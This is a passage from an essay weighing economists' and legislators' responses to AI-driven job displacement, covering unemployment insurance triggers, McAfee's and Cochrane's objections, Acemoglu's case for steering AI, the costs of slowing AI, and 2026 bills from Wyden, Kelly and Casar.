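Cochrane does object to some forms of help for workers. Employers hesitate to hire when dismissing people is expensive, so strong job protection can make it harder for the unemployed to find work just when they need it. He made this point about an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which told officials to look for early signs of disruption and consider measures such as subsidised employment and worker ownership. The objection applies to rules against dismissal, but not to paying people while they look for work, which leaves firms free to hire and fire.

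He also criticised the signatories for skipping the usual first step in economics. Anyone who wants to regulate should identify a market failure, show that the regulation would correct it, and consider how the regulation might fail. This is a fair test, and some kinds of preparation pass it more easily than others:

- **Public data.** A national survey helps every worker, firm and researcher, but no single firm gains enough from it to pay for it. Cochrane replies that economists are already producing plenty of papers on AI. But more papers can't replace records that nobody has collected.
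- **Unemployment insurance.** Private insurers would struggle to sell it, because the people most likely to lose their jobs would be the keenest to buy it, and a recession would bring millions of claims at once.
- **Steering.** Here economists disagree about whether there is a market failure and whether governments could fix it.

### McAfee's rewritten statement

In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee rejected the statement's call to steer AI but kept the words "must act now". He replaced the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" in its third point with "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever challenges AI brings.

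McAfee calls the original approach "upstream governance", meaning setting up controls before anyone knows what the effects will be. He thinks existing institutions might cope, or the new controls might be mistakes. He wonders how many signers of the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments still think the pause would have been a good idea.

McAfee's version is closer to Korinek's argument than it may seem. A town can't predict which house will burn, but it has to buy a fire engine and train a crew before a fire starts. A government that wants to respond quickly to displacement likewise has to build the capacity in advance. McAfee and Korinek disagree mainly about whether governments should also try to influence which effects occur.

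McAfee doesn't say what the capabilities are, though. A quick response also needs quick decisions as well as good information, and the history of unemployment reform gives little reason to expect quick decisions from Congress. To avoid that delay, legislators could decide in advance what will happen if unemployment rises.

David Henderson, another free-market economist, agreed with the statement's first two points but objected to the word "steer", which sounded to him a lot like government control. He and McAfee both take the possibility of rapid change seriously but don't want to direct the technology.

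### What speed alone could justify

Wyden's latest bill includes a decision of this kind. Blake (2026) writes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The extra weeks would begin without anyone having to forecast AI's progress or agree on its effects. If AI changed the economy slowly, this part of the bill would cost little until the next deep recession, when it would be useful anyway.

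But 8.5 percent is a high threshold. In a labour force of about 170 million, roughly 7.7 million more people would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach it from November's 4.0 percent. Even if a fifth of programmers became unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about 0.7 points. A national trigger would therefore do little for workers in a single occupation that collapses, although it protects against mass displacement.

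The bill's "transition wages" are meant to cover narrower losses. They would give up to 26 more weeks of support to people who retrain after losing their jobs to technological change. It may be hard to decide who qualifies, because a company that blames AI for layoffs may also have overhired during the pandemic or be worried about a recession. Edwards thinks even the company might not know which reason mattered most.

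Edwards would help people who lose a job, whatever the cause, with a generous short-term benefit that almost anyone could claim, followed by longer support with counselling and retraining. She asks whether anyone would act differently if AI eliminated 7.5 million jobs instead of 7 million. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Helping everyone who loses a job avoids disputes about the cause, but it costs more from the start because people lose jobs every month for reasons unrelated to AI.

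Speed strengthens the case for better data and automatic support, because both have to exist before they are needed. The case doesn't require confidence that rapid change is coming. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of hardship if the transition were fast. It is worth the money if the chance of a fast transition is above 5 percent. The required probability depends on the policy. If preparation cost $15 billion and prevented the same hardship, the chance would have to be above 75 percent.

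### The dispute over steering

Acemoglu wants more than a safety net. In a post that Axios quoted, he argued that AI companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can do whatever people can, amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He concluded that steering AI's development must be "a first priority".

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One gives such detailed instructions that an airline could use untrained workers. The other suggests tests and procedures to a qualified mechanic, who still makes the judgements. Both could make repairs cheaper, but only the second keeps the mechanic's skill valuable. Acemoglu and his co-authors want companies to build more tools of the second kind.

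A sceptic would ask why airlines don't already buy the better tool. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that managers may automate to reduce workers' bargaining power, even when this makes the economy poorer. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 at a very profitable firm but could earn only $80,000 elsewhere, and a machine could do the job for $90,000. The firm saves $10,000 by switching, but the worker loses $20,000, so together they are $10,000 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that the American tax system adds to the problem by taxing hiring more heavily than buying software.

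In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans found it hard to see how their analysis of market failure leads to the policies they recommend, which include stronger competition, more AI expertise in government and looser licensing rules. He also pointed out that a tool that lets less skilled people do expert work may reduce experts' pay, as mass literacy did for the minority who could already read, though few people would call universal education bad for workers.

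Noah Smith declined to sign the statement because he thought his signature might later be used to support policies he hadn't seen, most likely steering AI. He argues that nobody can tell whether a new technology will assist workers or replace them. James Watt couldn't have predicted most uses of the steam engine. Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists shows that experts can be wrong even about a single occupation.

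Smith's argument works well against a committee that chooses which AI research to fund according to its predicted effects on jobs. It is weaker against policies that don't require such predictions. Taxing labour and software equally would remove a tax bias without anyone having to identify which inventions are good for workers. Public buyers can also test a product before they pay for it. American government programmes cover 43 percent of the country's health spending, so they could favour tools that let nurses do more and drop any that fail.

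Governments can change how fast an industry adopts a technology. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Even this success took longer than "a few years", and it doesn't show that governments can predict what a technology will do to jobs.

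The speed of the transition does little to settle whether governments should act before its effects are visible. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that he has argued for redirecting technology for almost two decades, and he and his co-authors doubt that AGI is close. The worker in the $100,000 job would lose just as much in a slow transition. Rapid progress could make redirecting technology more urgent if companies soon become committed to automation, but it would also leave governments less time to learn which policies work.

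Steering technology may also work less well in the extreme transition that Korinek warns about. In his Bank of England keynote, he summarised his work on steering with Joseph Stiglitz. When governments can't redistribute income without cost, it is efficient for them also to favour technologies that raise the pay of the lowest earners. But steering becomes "less powerful and less desirable" as labour's role in the economy declines, presumably because higher wages help people less when they get less of their income from work. Governments would then probably have to rely more on redistribution.

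### Would it help to slow AI down?

The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow AI down, but some politicians have proposed doing so. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a moratorium on data centres in March 2026, according to *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*. The speed of the transition is a direct argument for such policies, since stretching it from five years to ten in the earlier example would avoid all 6,000 dismissals.

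Delay also has a cost. Suppose each of the 20,000 jobs that disappear pays $60,000 a year and AI does the work 11 percent more cheaply, as Acemoglu once assumed. Stretching the transition to ten years would delay each saving by two and a half years on average, at a total cost of $330 million. If each of the 6,000 dismissed workers would otherwise lose $50,000, the delay would prevent losses of $300 million, about equal to its cost. If AI halved the cost of the work, the delay would cost $1.5 billion, and compensating the workers would be much cheaper.

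Slowing AI therefore makes most sense if it displaces many people and saves little money. Someone who expects a huge boom should prefer compensating displaced workers, provided the government pays the compensation. Supporters of a slowdown would also have to show that other countries wouldn't go ahead anyway. And they would have to show that workers would use the extra time, since many English handloom weavers ended up poor despite having decades to adjust.

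Regulation can also have unintended effects. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* gives the example of the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but increased market concentration. The essay supports the statement's call to understand AI's economics but warns that politicians may hear only the call to do something.

### What has happened since July 2026

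The organisers have kept working on the first half of their third point, understanding the economics of AI. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published the revised payroll study of young workers, and in September Korinek and colleagues released their scenarios for growth and unemployment.

On 7 August, Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced a House bill to address the threat of mass unemployment (Representative Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). In September, Mark Kelly introduced a Senate bill that would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay for a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

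Gina Raimondo, who signed the statement, endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's bill and urged legislators to "begin to act now". Jason Goldman, the former White House digital chief, also supports the bill and recalled building internet platforms and seeing policy arrive "years after the consequences did". Both comments come from Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, so they show who supports the bill but not how much support it has.

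Wyden introduced his bill on 23 October, together with a separate proposal to tax data centres. The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) places it in a series of recent bills, many of them focused on training. Democrats are in the minority in the Senate, so Wyden's bill has little chance of passing without Republican support.

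Parts of it closely resemble the 2021 overhaul, which included higher benefits and cover for the self-employed. Cochrane might call these "the same old answers in search of a new question", as he did Newsom's order. But a reform can be old because the problem it addresses was never fixed. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI's pace is "no excuse" for withholding policies that would help workers today. On that view, better unemployment insurance would be worthwhile even if AI took forty years to change the economy.
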